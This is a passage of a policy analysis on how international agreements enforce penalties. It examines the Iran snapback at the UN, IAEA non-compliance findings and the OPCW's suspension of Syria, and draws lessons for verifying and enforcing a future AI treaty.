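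In *What You Should Know about "Snapback"*, the retired American ambassadors Pickering and Luers (2020) argued that a state cannot end its participation and remain a participant. The White House had said in 2018, in nearly those words, that the United States was ending its participation, and American lawyers had told the International Court of Justice the same. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, said at the time that Washington was not using Resolution 2231 because the United States was out of the deal. By January 2020 Bolton had left office and was arguing that the United States could use the resolution after all, as Sievers and Daws record.

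Pickering and Luers also objected that the United States had skipped the steps an accuser is supposed to take under the deal, which are to exhaust the dispute stages and describe its efforts to the Council. They invoked good faith as well, because the United States had withdrawn first, and its withdrawal had led to the Iranian breaches it now complained about.

Craft had a respectable case on the wording alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) points out that the deal has no withdrawal clause, that the resolution doesn't address a power that stops keeping its commitments, and that "participants" could mean either a permanent list or the members in July 2015. The good-faith objection matters more for anyone designing a new agreement, because if Craft was right, a party could break a deal, wait for the other side to respond in kind,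 and then have the other side punished for responding.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members declared in writing that the United States had no standing to trigger the snapback, and the E3, America's allies, were among the first. The Council's president for August, the Indonesian ambassador, wrote that Pompeo's letter had no legal effect. American diplomats urged Indonesia, and then Niger as the next president, to introduce the draft that would continue the relief so that the United States could veto it, but neither did.

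The sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted, so the lack of a draft should not have mattered. On that basis, Pompeo declared on 19 September that they were back in force. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote the same day that he could not act while it was uncertain whether the procedure had started, and nearly everyone continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. The Biden administration withdrew Pompeo's claim in February 2021.

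The thirteen members could not vote to stop the penalty, so they denied that anyone had triggered it. Resolution 2231 prevented states from vetoing the snapback, but they could still block it at the first step by disputing who counts as a participant. Gowan and colleagues found no person or body in the UN system with the authority to rule on that question. The International Court of Justice might have given an opinion, but the Council would have had to ask for one, and the answer could have taken months.

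Iran really was over its limits, so the trigger was not wrongful in the plain sense. The dispute was over whether the accuser had the right to use it. An AI agreement with a single-party trigger would therefore need a rule on which parties are in good standing. Taking the right to accuse away from any violator would be a poor rule, because a country facing a penalty would reply that its accuser had cheated first, and the penalty would be delayed while somebody investigated both.

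It would be safer to base a party's standing to trigger penalties on facts that nobody has to investigate, such as whether it has announced its withdrawal or turned away a scheduled inspection. The United States would have failed that test in 2020 because it had already announced its withdrawal. A government that stayed in the agreement and cheated secretly would still pass, but the alternative is to let every accused country challenge its accuser's compliance. The agreement would also have to name someone who can rule on standing within days.

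### The European trigger of August 2025

Five years later, the snapback was about to lapse. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, which would also end the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear programme. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60% and, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June, had suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Russia and China had not condemned this. According to Davenport, if the E3 let the date pass, the Council would be unlikely to apply any new pressure unless Iran openly moved to build a weapon.

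In early August the three governments offered to postpone the deadline by six months if Iran returned to negotiations and dealt with the most urgent concerns about inspections. Iran did not accept, and on 28 August the three governments notified the Council of significant non-performance. France's ambassador later justified the notification to the Council by saying that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019, had since exceeded every limit in the deal, and had restricted the inspectors so severely that they had lost track of large parts of the programme.

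On 19 September, the Security Council rejected a draft resolution that would have continued sanctions relief for Iran. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 to April 2026 and lost by the same numbers, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The old sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York, at midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

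With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even if no permanent member could have vetoed it. The inverted veto still decided the outcome. If the Council had voted under its ordinary rule on whether to impose sanctions, and every member had kept to its position, nine would have voted yes, just enough to pass a resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed it. The same positions led to sanctions instead of a deadlock because the negotiators of 2015 had reversed the question put to the Council.

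The Security Council did not determine that Iran was in significant non-performance, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported that it had. Three governments asserted the violation, and the Council failed to adopt a resolution that would have prevented the penalty. The evidence against Iran was strong, but the procedure would have run the same way if it had been weak.

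The restored resolutions forbid Iran to enrich uranium at all, restrict its missile programme, bring back the arms embargo, and impose travel bans and asset freezes on dozens of people and organisations. They also authorise states to seize forbidden cargo.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure. Russia's ambassador told the Council there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for it and called the E3 chronic violators of the deal. China's ambassador blamed the American withdrawal, which had deprived Iran of promised economic benefits and, in his view, left it no choice but to scale back its compliance. Iran's ambassador said his government recognised no obligation to carry out the decision, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*.

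Their legal case against the Europeans was a version of the one that had defeated Washington. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) argued that the procedure has to begin with a referral inside the deal. The E3 had made such a referral in January 2020, but the participants then extended the time limit without setting a new date, so it is debatable whether that stage ever ended. The British ambassador replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant. Her position was close to that of Craft, whose claim London had rejected in 2020 on the ground that the United States was no longer a participant.

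Iran also argued that the E3 had forfeited the right to trigger the sanctions by failing to meet their own commitments. Its deputy ambassador repeated this to the General Assembly in October 2026 and added that the Council's failure to act in September 2025 could not make an invalid procedure valid, according to *قدردانی ایران از وتوی چین و روسیه علیه سوءاستفاده آمریکا*, a report in the Iranian newspaper Kayhan. The second argument is a problem for any penalty that starts by default. In an ordinary vote a majority explicitly approves the sanctions, whereas the Council's silence is supposed to count as consent under Resolution 2231. A state that considers the procedure invalid will not accept that the Council consented.

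The Europeans had a better claim to standing than the United States had in 2020, since they had never left the deal. Seven other Council members voted with France and the United Kingdom, whereas only one had supported the United States. UN officials treated the sanctions as restored, and Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, proposed eight people for the panel of experts that would monitor them, a step Guterres had declined to take in 2020. The trigger's wording was identical both times, but different states used it, and more governments and officials were willing to treat the result as real.

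### Who applies the restored sanctions

UN members are legally required to carry out the Council's sanctions, but the Council depends on them to do it. Davenport warned in 2025 that Russia and China might ignore the sanctions and that other states might see them as unjust, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iran before exhausting diplomacy.

A year later, states disagreed about whether the sanctions were legally in force. European governments said they would comply. By June 2026 the Council's sanctions committee for Iran had received 13 requests to exempt particular assets from the freeze, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Some states therefore appear to be freezing Iranian assets, since they would not need exemptions otherwise. China and Russia responded to each request by writing that they did not recognise the committee and did not consider themselves bound.

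That committee, named after Resolution 1737, is supposed to oversee the sanctions, and it decides by consensus. The inverted veto had prevented Russia and China from stopping the penalty, but they could again block the daily work of running it. The revived committee held no meetings in its first nine months. It had no chair, because the Council could not agree on one. China and Russia apparently blocked an American proposal to update the list of sanctioned people and companies, and they blocked DiCarlo's eight experts too.

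In March 2026, Russia and China tried to prevent the Security Council from discussing the committee. According to two United Nations transcripts, Russia's ambassador said Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 without a snapback, while his British colleague said the process was complete and six resolutions were back in force. Russia and China lost the vote eleven to two, with two abstentions, as Reuters' *US and allies clash Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026) reported. They could not block the discussion because the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

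The veto does apply to mandates. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the panel of experts. The vote was again eleven to two with two abstentions, but this time the two votes against were vetoes, which ended the panel (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). A week earlier, Russia's ambassador had told the Council that Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return under any circumstances (quoted in The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

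Without the panel, the remaining evidence of violations comes from the accusers. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said on 1 October that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and that Iran had exported arms to Russia, Venezuela and African countries. Another American diplomat accused Russia of supplying attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA. If the embargo is in force, these transfers would clearly breach it. No independent body has checked either claim, as the panel's experts would have done.

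Washington now wants a monitoring panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The veto would not apply to it, but states that reject the snapback are unlikely to accept reports from a body the United States assembled. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* notes that Waltz did not explain how the panel would work. Britain's ambassador, MacIntosh, told the General Assembly in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the sanctions remain fully in force and bind every member state. That is a defensible reading of the resolution, but it is plainly wrong as a description of what Russia does.

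In the condition for deterrence, p × q × L > G, the snapback raised q, the chance that a penalty starts once others detect a violation, from close to zero to close to one. It could not do the same for L, the harm the penalty does to the violator. An arms embargo does little harm if the target's most likely suppliers ignore it. Davenport also expected hardly any economic effect, because the American sanctions of 2018 had already ended nearly all the trade that the deal permitted. A ban on chip exports to China would have the same weakness.

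Parties to an AI agreement could reduce the problem by choosing penalties that the likely accusers can carry out themselves. Few countries produce advanced chips or the machines for making them, so halting deliveries would take far fewer participants than an arms embargo. But this would help some accusers more than others, even if all had the same right to trigger the penalty. The United States could stop its own companies from selling to China and would need help from a handful of allies, while China would depend on those same allies to cut off the United States and could not expect them to do it.

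### The value of the threat

Defenders of the snapback can reply that its purpose was to give the Europeans bargaining power, so its success should not be measured by how many states obey the sanctions. The 30-day period between notification and penalty was designed for bargaining. The accuser sets a deadline that nobody else can move and keeps the power to call everything off. On the day they triggered the snapback, the E3 said they would use the time to pursue their offer of an extension or any other serious diplomacy.

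The threat produced some concessions. On 9 September, twelve days after the notification, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia's ambassador, who had good reason to deny that pressure works, told the Council that Iran had made serious progress on the European conditions. In the last days, Iran's foreign minister offered inspectors limited access to enrichment sites. The Europeans still demanded full access, an account of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and direct talks with Washington.

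The negotiations failed partly because the E3, not the United States, held the trigger. Iran wanted assurances against further military attack and relief from American sanctions. The E3 could promise neither, and could offer only to withhold a penalty that would have little economic effect. The United States had the most to offer, but it was outside the 2015 nuclear deal and had bombed Iran in June 2025. Davenport thought that pressure needed a credible way out to be effective, and in September it was unclear whether the United States was in a hurry to provide one.

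The snapback has a weaker record as a standing threat. The E3 could have used it from the moment Iran first exceeded the limits in 2019, yet Iran went on to enrich uranium to a level that no other state without nuclear weapons has reached. Tehran probably noticed how reluctant the Europeans were to use a penalty that would end the deal they were trying to save, though Iran might have gone further without the threat. For six years, five governments could each have acted alone, and none did until the power was about to expire. A smaller penalty, such as restoring one of the six resolutions at a time, would have been easier to threaten and to carry out.

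The E3 cannot threaten Iran with a second snapback, because a penalty that restores lifted sanctions can be used again only after someone has agreed to lift them. In September 2026 the British ambassador told the Council that inspectors had not been inside Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025, so the Cairo agreement had not delivered what it promised. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, which makes it impossible to say what the restored sanctions would have achieved on their own.

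## Iran at the IAEA: a verification body's finding

France, Germany and the United Kingdom restored the UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 without needing an inspector to confirm their complaint. An AI agreement could instead have an inspectorate's finding trigger the penalties. The usual model for such a body is the IAEA, which has dealt with Iran's nuclear programme for more than twenty years. Its findings on Iran have led to sanctions only when governments took further decisions.

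### Who decides what under Article XII.C

States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations. If something is wrong, Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out who acts:

1. Inspectors report the non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
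3. The Board, on which 35 member states have one vote each, decides whether there was non-compliance.
4. If there was, the Board calls on the state to remedy it at once.
5. The Board reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The Security Council then decides whether to impose sanctions, subject to the veto.

The agency's experts supply the facts, and their role ends when the Director General gives the report to the Board. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025) describes the determination of non-compliance as a political process that states carry out, even if they base it on technical findings. Some Board seats go to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the others by region. A finding requires a simple majority of those voting. No state has a veto, but Article XII.C does not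 stop an accused state on the Board from voting on its own case.

The Board can also impose mild penalties without the Council. It can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of nuclear material, and it can recommend that the full membership suspend a persistent violator's rights. These measures would have little effect on a state that had built a secret plant without the agency's help.

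The Board has a good deal of freedom over whether to make a finding. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) compares how the Board treated four countries while he was, or had recently been, head of the agency's safeguards department. The Director General reported in 2004 that South Korea had hidden experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, and a few months later that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. The Board made no formal finding against either country. Goldschmidt thinks both were non-compliant and that politics partly explains the lenient treatment of South Korea, although Seoul had disclosed its laboratory-scale experiments itself.

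Libya's case shows why some freedom in responding to a finding is useful. In December 2003, Libya admitted that it had worked on nuclear weapons for years. The Board found it non-compliant the following March but sent the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised Libya's cooperation. The Council welcomed Libya's decision to disarm, and the United States began lifting its own sanctions. If every finding had carried a fixed penalty, Libya would have had a reason not to confess. An AI agreement with automatic penalties would need an exception for violators who confess, and someone would have to judge whether each confession was complete.

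### Fifty-two months from disclosure to sanctions

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors investigated, and in November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities in breach of its obligations.

The Board could have found Iran non-compliant then. But the British, French and German foreign ministers had gone to Tehran in October, and Iran had agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. Goldschmidt cites these concessions as the main reason the Board did not send the case to the Security Council then.

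The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium. On 24 September the Board found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's tally (2005). Venezuela voted against, while Russia and China abstained. The Board normally acts by consensus, so each government's vote attracted attention. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* reported that observers attributed India's vote in favour to its new relationship with Washington.

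The resolution did not specify when the Board would report Iran to the Council. The Board voted to report Iran on 4 February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. In July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council imposed the first UN sanctions.

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exiles reveal the sites | 14 August 2002 | – | 0 |
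| Director General reports breaches | 10 November 2003 | 453 | 453 |
| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 684 | 1,137 |
| Board reports Iran to the Council | 4 February 2006 | 133 | 1,270 |
| Council imposes sanctions | 23 December 2006 | 322 | 1,592 |

The process took 1,592 days, or just over 52 months. In that time, 40,000 H100 chips could complete 21 consecutive training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

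The Security Council accounts for only a fifth of the delay. If the Board's finding had been the trigger, sanctions would have started 455 days sooner, but still more than three years after the disclosure. The Director General's report of November 2003 would have been much faster, because governments' decisions took up most of the remaining time. Even that report came 453 days after the disclosure, long enough for six of those training runs.

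The delay had some benefit, because Iran suspended enrichment for part of it, which the 2006 sanctions did not get it to do. Governments may reasonably postpone a penalty while the accused has stopped the activity that worries them. In an AI case, they would have to insist that the suspected training run stop during the talks and have a way to check that it had.

### The finding of June 2025

The Board found Iran non-compliant again on 12 June 2025. DW reported that 19 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), concerns uranium that Iran never declared. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at several sites, and the agency linked three undeclared locations to a secret programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. Since 2019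 Iran had failed to give a technically credible explanation. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying Iran had diverted any.

Iran announced a new enrichment site the same day (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, according to a later report by the Director General that the Iranian news site Tabnak published.

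The Board did not immediately report its finding to the Security Council. It has a duty to report non-compliance, but the Statute sets no deadline, and the June resolution left the timing open, as the 2005 resolution had. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the resolution say the Board put off the report at one meeting after another to give Iran more time. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. That was 454 days after the finding, compared with 133 days in 2005 and 2006. UN sanctions had returned before the Board reported, through the snapback, which did not depend on the Board.

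Iran's foreign ministry and atomic energy organisation called the June finding a "political resolution". The ministry had made a similar complaint in its *Statement by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs on IAEA Resolution* (2005), which blamed pressure from "certain powers with excessive ambitions". The charge became more serious after the war. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'* (2026), published by Al-Manar, the television channel of Iran's ally Hezbollah, accuses the agency of issuing, before each attack, unfounded warnings that the attackers then used as a justification.

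This is partly right about the timing, since the United States and three European governments wrote the resolution and decided when to put it to a vote. But Israel was already preparing for possible strikes when the Board met, according to Axios' *Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure* (2025), so the finding probably did not lead it to attack, though it may have made the attack easier to defend. The politics of the vote also does not explain how the uranium particles got there, and the finding could be accurate even if it gave a government a pretext.

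An AI inspectorate would face the same problem. A formal finding of violation would be the most credible evidence available to a party that wanted to sabotage or bomb a data centre under Article XII of the MIRI draft. Even if the finding triggered only a chip embargo under the treaty, a government that wanted to use force could immediately cite it as justification.

### When the accused site has been bombed

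By September 2026 the dispute had moved from old uranium traces to inspectors' access. They could not check the bombed sites or Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, and the Director General reported that this lack of access was itself a matter of compliance. Iran's ambassador replied that safe access was "materially impossible" because of the American and Israeli strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran had let inspectors into sites that were not hit, such as the Bushehr power reactor.

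The Iranian case shows a gap in any rule that treats refused access as a violation. If an accuser damages a data centre and the owner then keeps inspectors out, the accuser has helped cause the violation. The rule would need an exception for sites that another party has attacked, with an early deadline for inspecting whatever can safely be reached. Without that deadline, a guilty state could use the attack as an excuse to refuse inspections for years.

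### Syria, and the votes of Russia and China

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. The IAEA concluded in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria non-compliant and, in the same resolution, reported it to the Security Council. The Council discussed the case in a closed meeting in July and took no action.

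| Board decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, finding, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained | Not yet reported |
| Iran, report, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | In favour | Sanctions in December 2006 |
| Syria, finding and report, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | Against | No action |
| Iran, finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against | Not yet reported |
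| Iran, report, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against | A meeting in October 2026 |

The Board had a comfortable majority in every vote. The Council imposed sanctions only in the one case where Russia and China had supported the report. Russia and China even tried to prevent the October 2026 meeting, but failed, according to the Israeli news site Davar. Five votes on two countries are not much evidence, but they fit the way the Council works.

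In the condition for deterrence, p × q × L > G, the chance q that a penalty follows detection is now b × c, where b is the chance that the Board makes a finding and c is the chance that the Council then acts. The Board made a finding on Syria but the Council did not act, so b turned out to be one and c zero, and Syria faced no UN penalty despite the evidence of a reactor.

The Board's record is also weak evidence of how it would treat a great power. The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of safeguards non-compliance to that date. All six concerned states without a permanent seat on the Council, because the NPT does not require the recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would have to start by inspecting the United States and China.

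### Giving the finding automatic consequences

Goldschmidt proposed that the Council adopt a general resolution in advance, binding on every state, so that it would not have to decide each case later. A state that the IAEA found non-compliant, and that did not cooperate fully, would have to suspend uranium enrichment and other sensitive activities for a time. Under a second resolution, a state that left the NPT after such a finding would have to surrender the equipment and material it had acquired under safeguards. The Council has never adopted either resolution, but together they come close to an automatic penalty triggered by a verification body's finding. World Trade Organization panels show that governments will sometimes accept binding findings, at least about trade.

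The cooperation condition would have protected Libya after it confessed. It would also have given Iran something to dispute in 2003, when it was partly cooperating.

A finding by an international body is harder to dismiss than an accusation by one rival, such as Washington's in 2020. According to the Arms Control Association, in September 2026 Russia and China joined Iran in condemning the Board's report, arguing that it risked politicising what should remain a technical matter. Even states that reject the Board's votes therefore find it useful to defend the inspectors' technical role.

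That is an argument for giving the trigger to the experts instead of the Board. Goldschmidt also suggested a step in this direction, which was to treat any special report by the Director General on a particular state as a report of non-compliance unless it says otherwise. He thought the staff were unlikely to respond by burying serious breaches in their annual report, because a cover-up that came to light would ruin the agency's credibility. This reasoning is less convincing once a penalty follows automatically, because the Director General and every interested government would know that signing the report could shut down a country's enrichment plants.

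The Board would behave differently as well. Its decisions need a majority of those voting, excluding abstentions. In June 2025, with three votes against, four in favour would have been enough if everyone else had abstained. Governments risk little by abstaining when a finding is only a statement. If the finding cut off a major trading partner's chips, some of the 11 that abstained would probably vote against it, and the accused would lobby the rest. Removing the Council's veto therefore raises c to one but lowers b.

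### Where the pressure would go

The IAEA Statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments, and members promise not to influence the staff. But the Statute also puts the Director General under the Board's control. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the full membership, so a Director General who wants another term depends on governments, as in the MIRI draft. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had contradicted its claims about Iraq. It dropped its opposition when other governments would not join it.

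Wanting a different job can have the same effect. In May 2026 Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, was one of four candidates for UN Secretary-General, according to Newsday (2026). Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate, so the United States, Russia and China could each have ended his candidacy while he was reporting on Iran. There is no sign that this changed his reports. An AI agreement could reduce the temptation by giving the head of its verification body a single long term and barring them from other international posts for some years afterwards.

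States can also use the agency's funding to influence it. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so 12 of the 35 Board members can block it. A state loses its vote only when its unpaid contributions reach two years' worth, so a large contributor could withhold most of two years' payments and keep voting on findings.

The accused can also punish the inspectorate by withdrawing access. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that when the Board passed a resolution in November 2025 calling on Iran to account for its enriched uranium, Iran cancelled the agreement it had signed in Cairo on resuming inspections. Inspectors who expect this may soften a report to keep their access. The threat is weaker if withdrawing access also triggers a penalty.

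Finally, the agency relies on information from its members, and the Statute lets them judge what would be helpful to share. A government can pass on evidence against a rival and withhold evidence against a friend. Inspectors can at least test what they receive. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States invaded Iraq about two weeks later, and the agency had no power over a government that was prepared to act without a finding.

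### What AI inspectors would have to judge

Nuclear inspectors mostly measure material. They can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and compare the results with the state's declaration. Uranium particles remain for decades, so the agency could question Iran in 2019 about a programme from the early 2000s. An AI training run leaves no such residue. If the developer erases the logs and copies the finished model elsewhere, inspectors who arrive a year later will find only the chips and will be unable to tell what they were used for.

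A developer might divide one large run among several data centres, or train a new model on the output of an older one. Inspectors would also have to decide whether to treat the divided run as one, and whether the computation spent on the older model counts towards the new model's total. A treaty can settle some of these questions in advance, but developers will find arrangements that its drafters did not think of.

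Judging whether a model is dangerous is harder still. An inspector can measure uranium enrichment and compare the result with a fixed cap, but danger has no comparable measure, so two honest experts could test the same model and disagree. The body's findings would be easier to defend if they triggered penalties only for things it can observe, such as an undeclared cluster of chips, and someone else judged whether models are dangerous. Some developers of dangerous models would then escape penalties because they had declared everything.

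Inspectors would need to see code and training data to answer several of these questions. Companies guard both closely, so these inspections would conflict with secrecy more than counting chips would.

### Supporters and doubters of an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has named the IAEA as a possible model for governing AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea in June 2023. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that proposals differ, but most would have an international body set safety standards and monitor whether countries follow them. In some, the body would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

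Other plans also need a verification body, even though they are not built around one. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute when Wasil wrote, has proposed an "island" on which a single joint laboratory would do all research on superintelligence. Somebody would have to check that everyone else had stopped doing that research.

Wasil values the IAEA's inspections but doubts that the model solves the problem of enforcement, because penalties still depend on what the great powers want. He also points out that governments created the agency after the atomic bombings had shown the danger, while experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI will pose a comparable threat. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, raised a more basic objection in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to exercise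 centralised control over AI.

Most of the argument is about whether to have inspectors, and leaves open who would act on their reports. An AI agency modeled closely on the IAEA would leave the response to a board of governments and then to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action. Supporters who want the agency's findings to have automatic consequences are asking for a power that governments have never given the IAEA.

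Wasil expects compliance with any agreement to rise and fall, and he thinks an AI agreement could still succeed if it held long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems. That standard is reasonable for a joint laboratory with decades to work, but it is harder to apply to a secret training run, which could be finished during a lapse of a few months.

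## Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention: a two-thirds vote of the parties

The IAEA's Board of Governors can find a violation without the great powers' consent, but it has to leave sanctions to the Security Council. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons, can impose one penalty themselves, suspending a violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. They have done this once, to Syria in April 2021, with Russia and China voting against.

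The members had to vote to impose the suspension, so it was not an automatic penalty. An AI agreement could instead fix the penalty in advance and have the parties vote only on whether a serious violation occurred. The accuser would still need the same two-thirds majority.

### How the members vote

The Convention's 193 parties run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All of them sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year and elects 41 members to an Executive Council. Inspectors and other staff work in the Technical Secretariat under a Director-General.

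Under the Convention text published by the OPCW, the Conference should decide matters of substance by consensus if it can. If it cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to look for agreement. After that, the Conference can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members "present and voting". The Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes.

Abstentions do not count in the Conference, so a proposal passes if it gets at least two votes in favor for every vote against. In the Council, where a proposal needs 28 votes, abstaining has the same effect as voting no. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* gives the tallies for the 2018 votes on Syria, Arab News' *Syria condemned at toxic arms watchdog over sarin attacks* gives the 2020 tally, and Asharq Al-Awsat gives the 2021 tally.

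| Vote | Body | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let staff name perpetrators, June 2018 | Conference | 82 | 24 | 26 | 71 | Passed |
| Budget including that work, October 2018 | Council | 27 | 5 | 8 | 28 | Failed |
| Budget including that work, November 2018 | Conference | 99 | 27 | 18 | 84 | Passed |
| Deadline for Syria, July 2020 | Council | 29 | 3 | 9 | 28 | Passed |
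| Suspension of Syria's rights, April 2021 | Conference | 87 | 15 | 34 | 68 | Passed |

The rule on abstentions mattered more here than the fraction of votes required, though negotiators of an AI agreement would probably argue about the fraction. All three Conference votes would also have passed with a threshold of three quarters. But if abstentions had counted, the votes of June 2018 and April 2021 would have fallen short of two thirds, with 62% and 64% in favour.

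### Four years from attack to penalty

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW to identify the attackers. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) reports that the investigation found Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Syria responsible for releasing the nerve agent sarin in Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. That attack killed at least 90 people, including 30 children, according to a member's statement published by the OPCW (2021).

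The investigators reported on Khan Shaykhun in October 2017, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate (The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament). The OPCW's own staff could still determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, but they had no authority to say who (UN News, 2018).

Britain and its allies then took the matter to the Conference, where no member has a veto. A special session needs the support of a third of the members, and more than 64 governments backed the request (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). On 27 June 2018 the Conference told the staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria.

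Russia objected that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that assigning responsibility was part of that power. Other opponents said the Convention would have to be amended first. An amendment fails if a single party votes against it, so Syria alone could have blocked one. The supporters relied on the Conference's right to decide any question within the scope of the Convention. Their reading is reasonable, but it let the majority judge the limits of its own power, and a less scrupulous majority could do the same. An AI agreement should specify before anyone signs it who may name a violator.

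Opponents next tried to block the funding. In October the budget fell one vote short in the Council, although only five members voted against it, and the Conference passed it in November. A Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group to review the plans lost by 82 votes to 30. Russia had apparently also tried covert means. McLeish quotes a letter in which the Dutch defence minister said that Dutch intelligence had caught Russian military intelligence officers preparing to hack the OPCW's networks in April 2018. An AI inspectorate that held developers' code would be an even more attractive target.

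The new investigators published their first report on 8 April 2020. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and chlorine on its hospital between those dates. The sarin had the same chemical signature as samples from Syria's declared stockpile that OPCW laboratories had kept, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors of an AI training run could not count on physical evidence surviving for three years, as it did in Syria.

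In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind these attacks, disclose any others it still had, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights.

The penalty came 1,489 days, a little over four years, after the first Ltamenah attack, and about seven years after the attacks of 2014. For the first 460 days after Ltamenah, the staff had no authority to name those responsible. They needed another 651 days to set up a team and produce its report. After receiving the report, governments took another 378 days to impose the penalty. In those 378 days, 40,000 H100 chips could finish five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

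### What Syria lost and how it returned

Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in either body. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by all its obligations, as *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains. Its author, Abdulghany, heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights.

Diplomats told the news agency AFP that this was the maximum punishment the OPCW could impose, according to SpaceWar. The Convention forbids expelling a member. The Conference can recommend collective measures such as sanctions, but no government has to follow the recommendation. It can also refer a case to the Security Council, where Russia could have vetoed any action against Syria.

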